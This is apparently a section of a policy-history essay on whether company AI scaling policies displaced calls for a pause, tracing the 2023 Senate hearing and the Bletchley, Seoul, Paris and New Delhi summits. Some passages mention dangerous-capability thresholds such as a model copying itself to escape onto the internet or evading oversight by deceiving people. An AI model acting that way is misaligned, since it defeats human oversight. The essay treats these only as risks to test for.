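Blumenthal returned to the subject to warn against a pause. Adversaries were moving ahead, he said, and he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". Cory Booker, another Democrat, predicted that there would be no pause because no body existed that could enforce one. Marcus, the only witness who had signed the letter, agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems. Hawley had come closest to arguing for a pause, with one question to Montgomery.

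Booker's objection, that no body existed to enforce a pause, is weaker than Blumenthal's objection about foreign competitors. Congress could create such a body, and senators had spent much of that morning discussing a new agency that might have enforced a halt. Lindsey Graham wanted one that could grant and revoke AI developers' licences, and Peter Welch said that Congress absolutely had to create an agency. Foreign competitors are harder to deal with, since an American agency could not stop a Chinese laboratory.

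Other kinds of halt were much more welcome at the hearing. Blumenthal opened by saying that some uses of AI were so risky that Congress should restrict or even ban them. Marcus proposed a regulator with the power to recall products. Several senators spoke warmly of licensing, which works like a conditional halt with legal force because developers need a licence before building a powerful model and can lose it. No senator spoke in favour of a pause on a fixed date.

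### Thresholds before scaling policies

Altman's licensing proposal complicates any argument based on dates. He made it in his opening statement, well before Hawley asked about a moratorium. He suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities".

When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for specific rules, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests of dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape on to the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

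Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how a law could define which models it covered. Altman answered that the easiest way was to set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which regulators could move as methods improved. He preferred to define coverage by what a model can do, which he thought harder but more accurate. Thinking aloud, he named two such capabilities, manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create novel biological agents.

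These examples are close to the level 3 threshold that Anthropic published four months later. But under Altman's plan a public agency would decide, not the company, and it could put a developer out of business, as Graham pointed out and Altman accepted. On paper this was the stricter scheme. However, Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time, and not for what models could do at the time. His plan would therefore have let the next generation of models go ahead.

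His reply to Hawley also contained the reasoning of a scaling policy. He rejected "a calendar-clock pause" but expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and "need to take a pause", though he said it had not yet found anything like that. In May 2023, then, the head of a leading company was telling senators that a pause should depend on what developers find, and he offered this as a reason to reject an immediate one.

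The critics can fairly cite this, because it shows that the threshold idea was older than the policies named after it and that a company executive used it to argue against a pause in front of legislators. The date of Anthropic's policy rules out any role for published scaling policies in the spring refusals, but it does not rule out a role for the broader threshold-and-safeguard approach.

Most of the refusals came even earlier, which is a problem for the critics. The White House, the British ministers, the European legislators and the Pentagon officials had all replied by 3 May, and none of them mentioned capability thresholds. A few officials may have heard of the idea in private, but a minister who wanted to answer the letter with thresholds had good reason to do so publicly. Scully instead cited a white paper about general principles.

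Thresholds can also be used to define a pause. The letter's signatories called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman's plan would let developers above its threshold continue if they obtained a licence, and the critics object to that permission.

### The four tests

The first test is whether decision-makers had a pause before them. The table uses the scale introduced earlier, and its last column covers the second test, whether threshold language came first.

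| Who answered | How far an unconditional pause got | Public threshold proposal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Raised by outsiders | None cited |
| UK ministers | Formally put to officials | None cited |
| Members of the European Parliament | Recorded in an open letter by twelve members, short of an official text | None cited |
| Pentagon officials | Raised by outsiders | None cited |
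| US senators | Formally put to officials | Altman's licensing plan, earlier in the same hearing |

A pause was barely a serious political option anywhere. British ministers avoided a clear question about one. The twelve European legislators mentioned the moratorium and turned straight to other plans. The US Senate was the only place where someone with the power to act asked, as an open question, whether to pause, and two colleagues gave reasons not to. Even if that exchange made a pause a serious option, it lasted only a few minutes.

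The third test is whether statements link thresholds to the refusal to pause. Only Altman, a witness with an obvious interest in the outcome, clearly made that link. No senator repeated his argument against the pause. Blumenthal's reason was foreign rivals, and Booker's was enforcement. The prospect of licensing may have made it easier for both men to dismiss a pause, but neither said so.

On the fourth test, the outcome would very probably have been the same without the threshold idea. Defence officials had made the argument about rivals two weeks before Altman testified, and Blumenthal's version of it does not depend on licensing. Britain and the EU had set the pause aside without relying on thresholds. Their replies suggest they did so because they were already writing rules for AI, and it was easier to describe those rules as an answer to the letter than to consider a stop.

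A pause could still have lost support at an earlier stage, if people who would have asked for one turned to milder measures, but any such shift began without scaling policies. Fairfax, who feared extinction but asked for audits, looks like an example. He spoke in July, before any company had a scaling policy, and the alternatives he praised were the White House commitments and the government's taskforce on foundation models. Marcus had already settled for outside review of widely used products.

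None of this refutes the critics' predictions of October 2023, which concerned later decisions. Between April and July, British ministers went from questioning the letter's signatures to discussing superintelligence in the Lords, and they were preparing a summit. A government that had dismissed a pause when it was only mildly worried might have reconsidered once it was alarmed. Sunak gave his own answer on a moratorium that October, shortly before his government published its paper on responsible capability scaling.

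## Responsible capability scaling at the UK's Bletchley Park summit

In early September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, launched formal preparations for the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* lists five objectives, including a shared understanding of the risks, joint safety research, and measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. None of the five was to decide whether companies should keep building more powerful models. The government published the list on 4 September, about two weeks before Anthropic's scaling policy took effect, so it had made company safety measures a summit objective before any company had published a scaling policy.

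### The September request

Later that month Donelan asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* lists the nine areas the government asked about, beginning with responsible capability scaling. The rest were testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information, protecting model weights, letting outsiders report vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated material, researching AI's risks, preventing misuse, and checking training data. Many leading companies had already made promises on six of the nine in July, so responsible capability scaling was one of three additions. Its place at the top of the list is little evidence that the government considered it the most important, because officials later wrote that they had not ranked the areas by importance.

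Anthropic replied in a letter dated 5 October that it was "heartened that the British Government have advocated for Responsible Capability Scaling". So British officials were promoting the idea within 16 days of Anthropic's policy taking effect. They had probably known about it for longer, because METR and Karnofsky had been promoting it that year. It is unclear who first brought the idea to her department.

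Anthropic told the government that the most notable part of its policy was perhaps its commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. It wanted every frontier developer to adopt something similar, hoping for a "race to the top" in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because solving them would let them scale further. Anthropic removed the pause commitment in February 2026.

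The UK government published the companies' replies on 27 October. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. That was generous, since only Anthropic had published a full scaling policy. OpenAI was still writing its own, which it called a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without much growth in scale. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft also sent replies.

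### Seven practices for scaling

On the same day the government published its own guide to what a good reply might contain, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The chapter on responsible capability scaling recommends seven practices:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing and deploying it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Companies should consider unlikely but severe harms, and also the model's benefits.
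2. Set risk thresholds in advance. Each should be specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it, and low enough that the company does not overshoot the level it really fears.
3. Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess whatever risk remains.
4. Match the safeguards to the stage of development or release. A company should try a model in small, reversible ways before doing anything it cannot undo, such as publishing the weights.
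5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold and the agreed safeguards are not in place.
6. Share risk assessments and safeguards with government authorities and other AI companies.
7. Make named people accountable for key decisions, and let outsiders verify that the company is following its policy.

Officials wrote only a short passage on how companies should prepare to pause. They advised companies to be ready to stop training runs or reduce access to released models, to warn customers that this could happen, and to make contingency plans to limit the disruption. The rest of the passage is about open-source models, which a developer cannot recall. It does not cover how long a pause should last or what evidence should end it.

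Most of the constraint on a company comes from the practice on safeguards, under which it would commit to take certain steps only once the safeguards were in place. A company that followed both practices would have a conditional halt. The press release describes a developer saying beforehand at what level of dangerous capability it would "slow or, in fact, pause" its work. In April, ministers had avoided saying whether they supported an immediate pause, and six months later they were recommending a conditional one that might never start.

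The British version added to Anthropic's policy. Campos had complained that scaling policies never state how much risk is acceptable. The British officials wanted companies to define thresholds by the harm that would count as a breach, and suggested criteria for accepting risk, such as reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They also wanted companies to consult governments on the thresholds and to tell them when a model reached one. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared the two documents. One of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies should define verifiable risk thresholds. But the British paper doesn't give numbers for acceptable risk either, so Campos's main objection still applies to it.

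The chapter on sharing information goes further than the scaling practices in one passage, which would have companies explain to the relevant government authority, before training a model, why the training run does not pose an unacceptable risk. This resembles a licence application, except that no authority could refuse it. The officials conceded that the relevant authorities might not exist yet.

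The paper was not binding. The UK government wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted", and that the government was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination of measures. It called the paper a potential menu for a very small number of companies, and said those companies were best placed to judge what applied to them. It also warned that some items might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. The introduction identifies the government's advisers only by type, saying it had worked throughout with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society groups. Companies therefore helped to write the guide that the public was meant to use to judge them.

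Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, made a similar complaint that week in *Figuring on Biggering*. He argued that the AI industry's interests dominated the government's approach and that policymakers could not simply adopt companies' framing of an issue. Companies treat the risk of scaling as technical, something that tests on a model can reveal, but he thought much of the risk depended on how widely people use a technology. One car endangers the people near it, while thousands of cars clog and pollute a city and eventually force its planners to redesign it. He concluded that the government could not trust companies to scale responsibly by themselves.

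Stilgoe agreed with the critics that a company idea had entered policy with too little scrutiny, but he did not want a pause to prevent extinction. He dismissed such dangers as "imaginary risks from magical technologies" and thought the government should pay more attention to surveillance, labour rights, misinformation and greenhouse gas emissions. In his view, if scaling policies had displaced anything, it was attention to those subjects.

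### Sunak's answer on a moratorium

The day before the paper came out, Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted the statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He called a complete loss of control the most unlikely and extreme case, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He argued that governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", because the companies do not always understand what their models could become capable of and have some incentive to build the best models fastest.

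He proposed testing the models and announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to do so. He ruled out rushing to regulate. The prepared speech does not mention a pause or scaling policies.

A questioner then asked him about a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, and he did not back one. City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak* reported that he objected to early regulation of any kind in the same question session, and those objections would also rule out a moratorium. He said that encouraging innovation had historically been the right approach for the UK, and that it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it". Campaigners for a pause thought this lack of understanding was a reason for developers to stop until somebody did understand the technology.

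Neither stated reason involves capability thresholds or company policies, so both would have applied even if nobody had written a scaling policy. Sunak could have answered that companies were already agreeing to stop if their models became dangerous, since his government published a paper the next morning recommending such commitments.

### What ministers and experts discussed on 1 November

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day they split into eight roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains short summaries of the roundtables, which officials discussed with the chairs. The government published the summaries as the summit's host and noted that they were not British policy.

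A pause came up in the roundtable on losing control of frontier AI, chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. Participants thought existing models were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk, but they could not rule out that future models would pose one. According to the summary, stronger action might therefore be appropriate soon, such as tighter limits on some aspects of frontier AI development, "or potentially even a pause". People could then enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety.

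This is close to what the March 2023 letter had proposed. Unlike the conditional halt in a scaling policy, the pause would come before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. It is also vaguer than the letter, with no length, starting date or definition of the aspects that would stop. According to the summary, a pause would work only if governments could prevent "bad actors" from getting around it. Senator Booker had made a similar point in May when he said that nobody could enforce a pause.

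Donelan chaired the roundtable on what frontier developers should do "to scale capability responsibly", which was entirely about scaling policies. The question was worded as if developers would certainly scale. Some participants evidently did not accept this, because the summary begins with an unresolved argument over how far to scale and "whether capability scaling is inevitable". Participants agreed only that everyone must be prepared for the risks.

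Participants in Donelan's roundtable thought the companies' scaling policies needed to develop further within months, not years. They called the policies "just the baseline" and said they could not replace government standards and regulation. Hubinger and Christiano had hoped for this response when they argued that company policies would make regulation easier. But the group was discussing how to improve scaling policies, and gave only half a sentence to whether companies should scale at all.

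The other summaries contain no call for a pause, though some describe related measures. Participants in the roundtable on what scientists should do wanted off switches that nobody can remove, and wanted the companies selling AI to have to prove it safe. Participants in the roundtable on sudden advances in AI warned that nobody can withdraw an open-access model after release. Licensing was on the agenda for the session on national policy, but the published summary does not include anyone's views on it.

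### What the Declaration and the chair's summary left out

On the same day, the European Union and the 28 countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and gives their developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. It encourages developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. It does not mention a pause, scaling policies or thresholds.

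The delegates had almost no chance to put a pause in the Declaration, so they cannot be said to have dropped it. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg that British officials were circulating a draft dated 16 October and aimed to settle the final wording by 25 October. Teo's roundtable met a week after that deadline.

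The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published on 2 November to record the discussions of both days, lists eight "more ambitious policies" that participants wanted to return to at later summits. A pause is not one of them, although Teo's group had discussed it the day before. The debate over whether scaling is inevitable is not there either.

Scaling policies did better. According to the chair's summary, participants welcomed the *Emerging processes* paper and pushed all frontier developers to develop and publish safety policies. The table shows how each idea fared over eight days.

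| Text | Pause | Scaling policies |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's prepared speech, 26 October | Absent | Absent |
| *Emerging processes* paper, 27 October | Recommended only if a model passes a threshold without the agreed safeguards | One of nine processes |
| Roundtable summaries, 1 November | Possible for some frontier development | Subject of a whole roundtable |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Absent | Absent |
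| Chair's summary, 2 November | Absent from the list of more ambitious policies | Participants welcome the paper and urge companies to go further |

Some of the eight policies were strict. One suggestion was that governments might presume models dangerous until proven safe, either now or once the models reached certain capability thresholds. A model would have to pass through "gates" before release. Another suggestion was to give governments a role in testing models early in training. Multiple participants also wanted to put companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course.

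The gates are a conditional halt backed by a government, and if they applied to existing models they would have been tougher than any scaling policy. But a gate at release does not stop a company from training the next model, which a pause is meant to do. Between 1 and 2 November the most restrictive idea in the official record changed from stopping some development to holding back some releases. I doubt the officials who wrote the chair's summary made this change to protect scaling policies, since they were condensing two days of talks into themes and Teo's group seems to have raised the pause tentatively. Still, anyone who read only the summit's closing document would not have learned that participants had discussed a pause.

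The summit produced an agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with leading AI companies, recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. Under the plan, companies would let governments help test their next models before release. According to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, Sunak defended the voluntary approach by arguing that governments had to move quickly, but he indicated that testing would probably need a basis in law later.

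### ControlAI's campaign against scaling policies

Before the summit, campaigners tried to change its agenda. PauseAI, a protest group, held demonstrations in several countries on 21 October and planned another at Bletchley Park for the summit's first day. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) also describes a few London billboards in favour of a pause on scaling, and a larger campaign by a new organisation, ControlAI.

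ControlAI's proposals amounted to a partial pause by law. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argued that voluntary commitments from AI companies were an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. They wanted governments to set up a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and to impose a global cap on the computing power used to train any model. The cap would stop development above some level of power, as the March letter had asked, but would not end after six months. Andrea Miotti also worked at Conjecture, Connor Leahy's company.

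In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI later claimed to have reversed the endorsement of scaling policies, so much so that Sunak refused to use the term when asked about it directly. It also claimed to have ensured that the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies.

The claim about the communiqué is right that the Bletchley Declaration does not endorse scaling policies, but there is no sign that it ever would have. The passages of the 16 October draft that Milligan and Deutsch quoted do not mention them. Those passages already included the "particularly strong responsibility" of developers and the request for openness about plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities, and the final text kept both almost word for word. ControlAI dates its own founding to October 2023, so it would have had about two weeks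 at most to get scaling policies out of an earlier draft. It might have done so, or the reference might have been in a part of the draft that Bloomberg did not quote. A simpler explanation is that the signatories were unlikely to all endorse a practice that one American company had published a month earlier. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs that the negotiators had to keep the Declaration fairly general so that countries as far apart as the US and China could sign it.

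The government continued to endorse responsible capability scaling, so the claim to have reversed its endorsement is wrong. It published its scaling practices on 27 October, Donelan held a roundtable on them on 1 November, and the chair welcomed them in the summit summary on 2 November. A week later, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan told the House of Commons that she had been "advocating for responsible capability scaling", which she often called a smoke alarm for AI developers. Sunak may well have avoided the term, and his prepared speech is consistent with that, but Donelan, the minister in charge of AI policy, was still using it after the summit.

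ControlAI also took credit for a speech in which Sunak recognised AI as "a major extinction risk". He quoted the experts' statement on extinction, but he also called the danger unlikely and told people not to worry about it yet.

Apart from publicity and Sunak's speech, the achievements ControlAI listed were all about keeping scaling policies out of official texts. The list omits the global cap on computing power, which ControlAI had proposed that same month. Scaling policies may have drawn some effort away from the pause, because an organisation that wanted governments to stop AI development spent its first campaign on stopping them from endorsing scaling policies. It is unclear how far ministers would have listened to a campaign for the cap alone.

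### What officials told MPs

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, on 8 November, six days after the summit ended. Neither a pause nor scaling policies came up in any of the 103 numbered questions in the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023).

The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked which points in the communiqué or the roundtables had been hardest to agree. Clifford named three themes:

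- whether developers should release powerful models as open source;
- how broadly to define safety, and in particular whether it includes bias and unequal economic effects;
- how to treat countries that will use AI without having companies that can build the most powerful models.

A government's push for a pause would surely have been contentious enough to appear on this list. Clifford declined to describe the negotiations in detail, so his answer does not rule out a private proposal. More likely, Teo's group raised the idea and no country pursued it.

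Clifford's account of why the government held the summit may explain this. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Nobody, including their creators, could predict what these models would be able to do. He called 2023 "the calm before the storm" and thought the government's task was to be ready when the new models arrived.

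Clifford even described the commercial problem that a pause would address. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but he thought it could do so only because it had no serious rival. With competitors close behind, he thought, it would be under great pressure to release the next model early. His solution was for governments to test models before release. Nine companies had agreed to this, but the agreement was not binding, and he admitted that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

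Mian told the committee that the government had no plans for an AI bill, because regulators had not yet shown that they lacked the powers they needed. The MPs, who had recommended a narrow bill, pressed him hard and pointed out that the US and the EU were moving ahead with rules. They wanted the regulation of existing systems to catch up and were not interested in halting the next generation of models. Clark asked repeatedly about election deepfakes and the powers of the data protection regulator.

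Donelan reported on the summit to the House of Commons the next day. According to Hansard, Labour's Matt Rodda asked how the government would compel a new company to join a voluntary scheme, or stop an existing member from leaving, and called for binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models. Donelan replied that legislation would take about a year, and "we do not have a year to wait", because the next models would arrive within six months.

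Donelan's argument holds only if the government cannot control the arrival of those models. The pause proposed in the March letter was also six months long, but nobody in the chamber suggested using one to give Parliament time to legislate. Donelan accepted that the government would eventually have to pass a law, but she wanted to understand the risks first. The opposition wanted compulsory safeguards instead of voluntary ones, and both sides expected development to continue.

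### Did scaling policies displace a pause in Britain?

Bletchley took an unconditional pause further than the government's April replies had, moving it from "formally put to officials" to "recorded in an official text" on the scale used for the spring cases. I would call it politically live on 1 November, though only just. Teo was a minister, others with power to act attended the summit, and the summary of her roundtable presents a pause as an option for governments. It kept that status for about a day in the public record. A moratorium on artificial general intelligence had also been put directly to Sunak, who treated it as something to turn down.

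The order of events fits the critics' argument. British officials were promoting responsible capability scaling by 5 October at the latest, three weeks before Sunak's answer and nearly four weeks before the roundtables. The government had set the pause aside in April without relying on the idea of thresholds, but by autumn that idea was available to it.

No British minister is on record using scaling policies to answer a call for a moratorium. Sunak gave innovation and a lack of knowledge as his reasons for avoiding early regulation, and the summary of Teo's roundtable mentions compliance. Donelan defended scaling policies as a way to make companies do more, but she was resisting Rodda's proposal for regulation. The closest thing to a link is the government's description of scaling policies as plans for when a developer would "pause". An official who believed that companies already had such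 plans could reasonably feel that the subject was being dealt with, which is the false comfort that Leahy and Gabe predicted.

Scaling policies probably made no difference to the government's decision against a pause. It was unwilling to pass even a small AI bill or to make its own scaling practices compulsory, so it would have rejected a moratorium even without an alternative. Clifford and Donelan also both spoke of the next generation of models as a fact to prepare for, and that assumption would have ruled out a pause with or without Anthropic's policy.

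The critics have a better case about the agenda. One of the eight roundtables was devoted to scaling policies and none to whether development should continue, even though some people in Donelan's session wanted to discuss that. But the objectives of 4 September suggest that her roundtable would not have addressed that question even if the government had not taken up responsible capability scaling that month. They had already set the session's subject as measures that companies should take, and the other eight areas in Donelan's request would easily have filled the time.

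## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Before Bletchley, the UK government published scaling practices only as advice. Six months later, companies signed up to a version of them. The UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the two-day AI Seoul Summit they hosted together. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the 16 signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, in effect a scaling policy, before the next summit, in France.

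### What the companies promised

The UK government published the commitments as eight clauses, under which companies will:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where that is also appropriate;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduces them enough, monitor how close each model is, explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations;
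3. say how they will find and apply the safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
4. say what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy it at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
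6. give named roles and enough resources to the work inside the company;
7. report publicly on how they are carrying out the first six clauses, except where that would add to the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit;
8. explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's compliance.

Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate, but no government has a veto. A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as it is possible to tell whether the model has breached it. The commitments let a company state how much risk it will accept, as Campos wanted, but do not require it to.

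The company also does the checking itself. Because the eighth clause includes the words "if at all", the company could satisfy it by stating that no outsiders are involved.

If a model breaches a threshold, the company follows a process it wrote itself. It first looks for better safeguards, and it has to stop only if none can bring the risk back down. There is no penalty for carrying on. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain why in public. Anthropic did explain why when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new policy lets it keep developing because its competitors do, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth clause.

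The companies' promise covered development as well as release, which brings it closer to a pause than ministers made it sound. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan said the companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models". A company could do that while still training ever more powerful models in private.

Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on its March 2023 letter, welcomed the companies' promise "to halt their models where they present extreme risks". This might suggest that he had settled for less than a pause, but he added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the promise. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it laid the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Both remarks fit Hubinger's prediction that company policies would lead to law, but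 they come from a British government press release, which was unlikely to include hostile reactions.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that voluntary programmes weaken demand for stricter rules, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports a possible example in AI. Its reporters asked Donelan's department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. A month earlier, Politico had reported that three of the four major developers that agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had not yet done so. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Officials therefore answered a question about binding rules by pointing to companies' promises, as the critics had feared, but the question was about compulsory safeguards, not a pause.

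### What the governments promised

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. They only "note" the companies' commitments in the text, which the Australian Government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further on the second day. They recognised in a statement that governments have a role, alongside companies, academics and civil society, in identifying thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

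The ministers described two kinds of capability that might pose such risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy had covered much the same risks, which by May 2024 appeared in a text that 27 governments had signed.

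The UK government reported that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". In their own, more cautious wording, the ministers planned to work with others to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit. They did not say what any government would do when a model crossed one.

The companies and the ministers both defined a threshold as the point where risk becomes severe without added safeguards. Neither text sets a point at which development should stop regardless of safeguards.

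Neither the three texts that leaders and ministers adopted in Seoul nor the British account of the ministers' session mentions a pause, a moratorium or a halt ordered by governments. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention a pause either, and only the published roundtable summaries recorded that participants there had discussed one. A minister in Seoul could likewise have raised a pause without the published agreements mentioning it.

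### Paris, February 2025

France ran the third summit with India on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deliberate move away from safety towards AI adoption. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, which helped France attract investment but made consensus much harder.

The proposals on thresholds were due by the Paris summit. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the European think tank CFG, urged the governments that had signed in Seoul to agree on concrete actions in Paris. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, also wanted concrete actions instead of further voluntary commitments.

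The final statement did contain some actions, but on other subjects. According to CSIS, its 61 signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to pay more attention to AI's environmental impact, and to create a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. None of these sets a threshold or ties development to safeguards. The statement still commits its signatories to AI that is "safe" as well as "secure and trustworthy", as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes it, but it drops any condition that a company could fail to meet.

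Nine months after ministers had undertaken to identify thresholds, experts were still debating whether to have them. The agenda in *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists a session that included a presentation of an OECD survey on the subject and a panel called "Why (or why not) thresholds?", with a technology specialist from the EU's AI Office among the speakers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports insights from the summit, describes some agreement among developers, who often set thresholds for the same dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. But participants found it hard to translate a risk threshold ("this much chance of this much harm") into a capability threshold ("the model can do this task"), and vice versa. In August 2025 the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) still found it unclear which thresholds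 would be appropriate and how anyone should set them.

The companies did better than the governments, though as a group they missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by March 2025, including four that joined after the summit, and 12 companies that had published a policy. An earlier edition compared three of the policies and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. CSIS reports that none of the firms presented its framework in Paris, where they showed new products instead.

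### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. In July 2025, a British minister repeated the spokesperson's criticisms almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation (Twycross, 2025).

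Taken at face value, Britain objected that the text was too weak. The Future of Life Institute also thought it was too weak and urged countries not to sign. But the British government did not ask for thresholds to be put back, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States did not. The United States declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

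Nobody is on record as having refused because of thresholds or a pause, which is unsurprising, since the statement offered neither.

### The case for speed

Vice-President JD Vance gave the clearest argument for speed. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI's development now would unfairly benefit established companies and "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. Excessive regulation, he said, "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted international rules that fostered the technology instead of strangling it. The Spectator's *Read* also quotes him as saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

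Vance's argument applies to much milder measures as well as to a pause. He objected to restrictions as such and did not say that companies' safeguards made a halt unnecessary. On his reasoning, a legal threshold would be a smaller version of the same mistake. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, drew the same conclusion. It wrote in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that interest groups at earlier summits had tried to slow or even pause AI and that Washington now wanted no part of such efforts. Like Vance, it made little distinction between people who wanted to slow AI development and people who wanted to stop it.

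The hosts were friendlier to regulation but also wanted to move faster. DW (2025) reported that President Emmanuel Macron promised a "Notre Dame de Paris strategy" for AI, referring to France's rebuilding of the cathedral within five years of the 2019 fire. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* quotes him applying it to data centres and to "authorisation to go to the market". He wanted Europe to "resynchronise with the rest of the world". Participants at Bletchley had suggested "gates" before release, and Macron now wanted faster approvals.

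He wanted to keep the rules, telling the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." According to DW, his closing address combined a call to cut red tape with a defence of regulation that would make AI trustworthy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of investment on top of €150 billion that private companies had pledged.

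### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi. The full text, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains no thresholds, conditional halt or pause, and does not use the word "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security, technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The declaration describes most of its initiatives as voluntary or non-binding.

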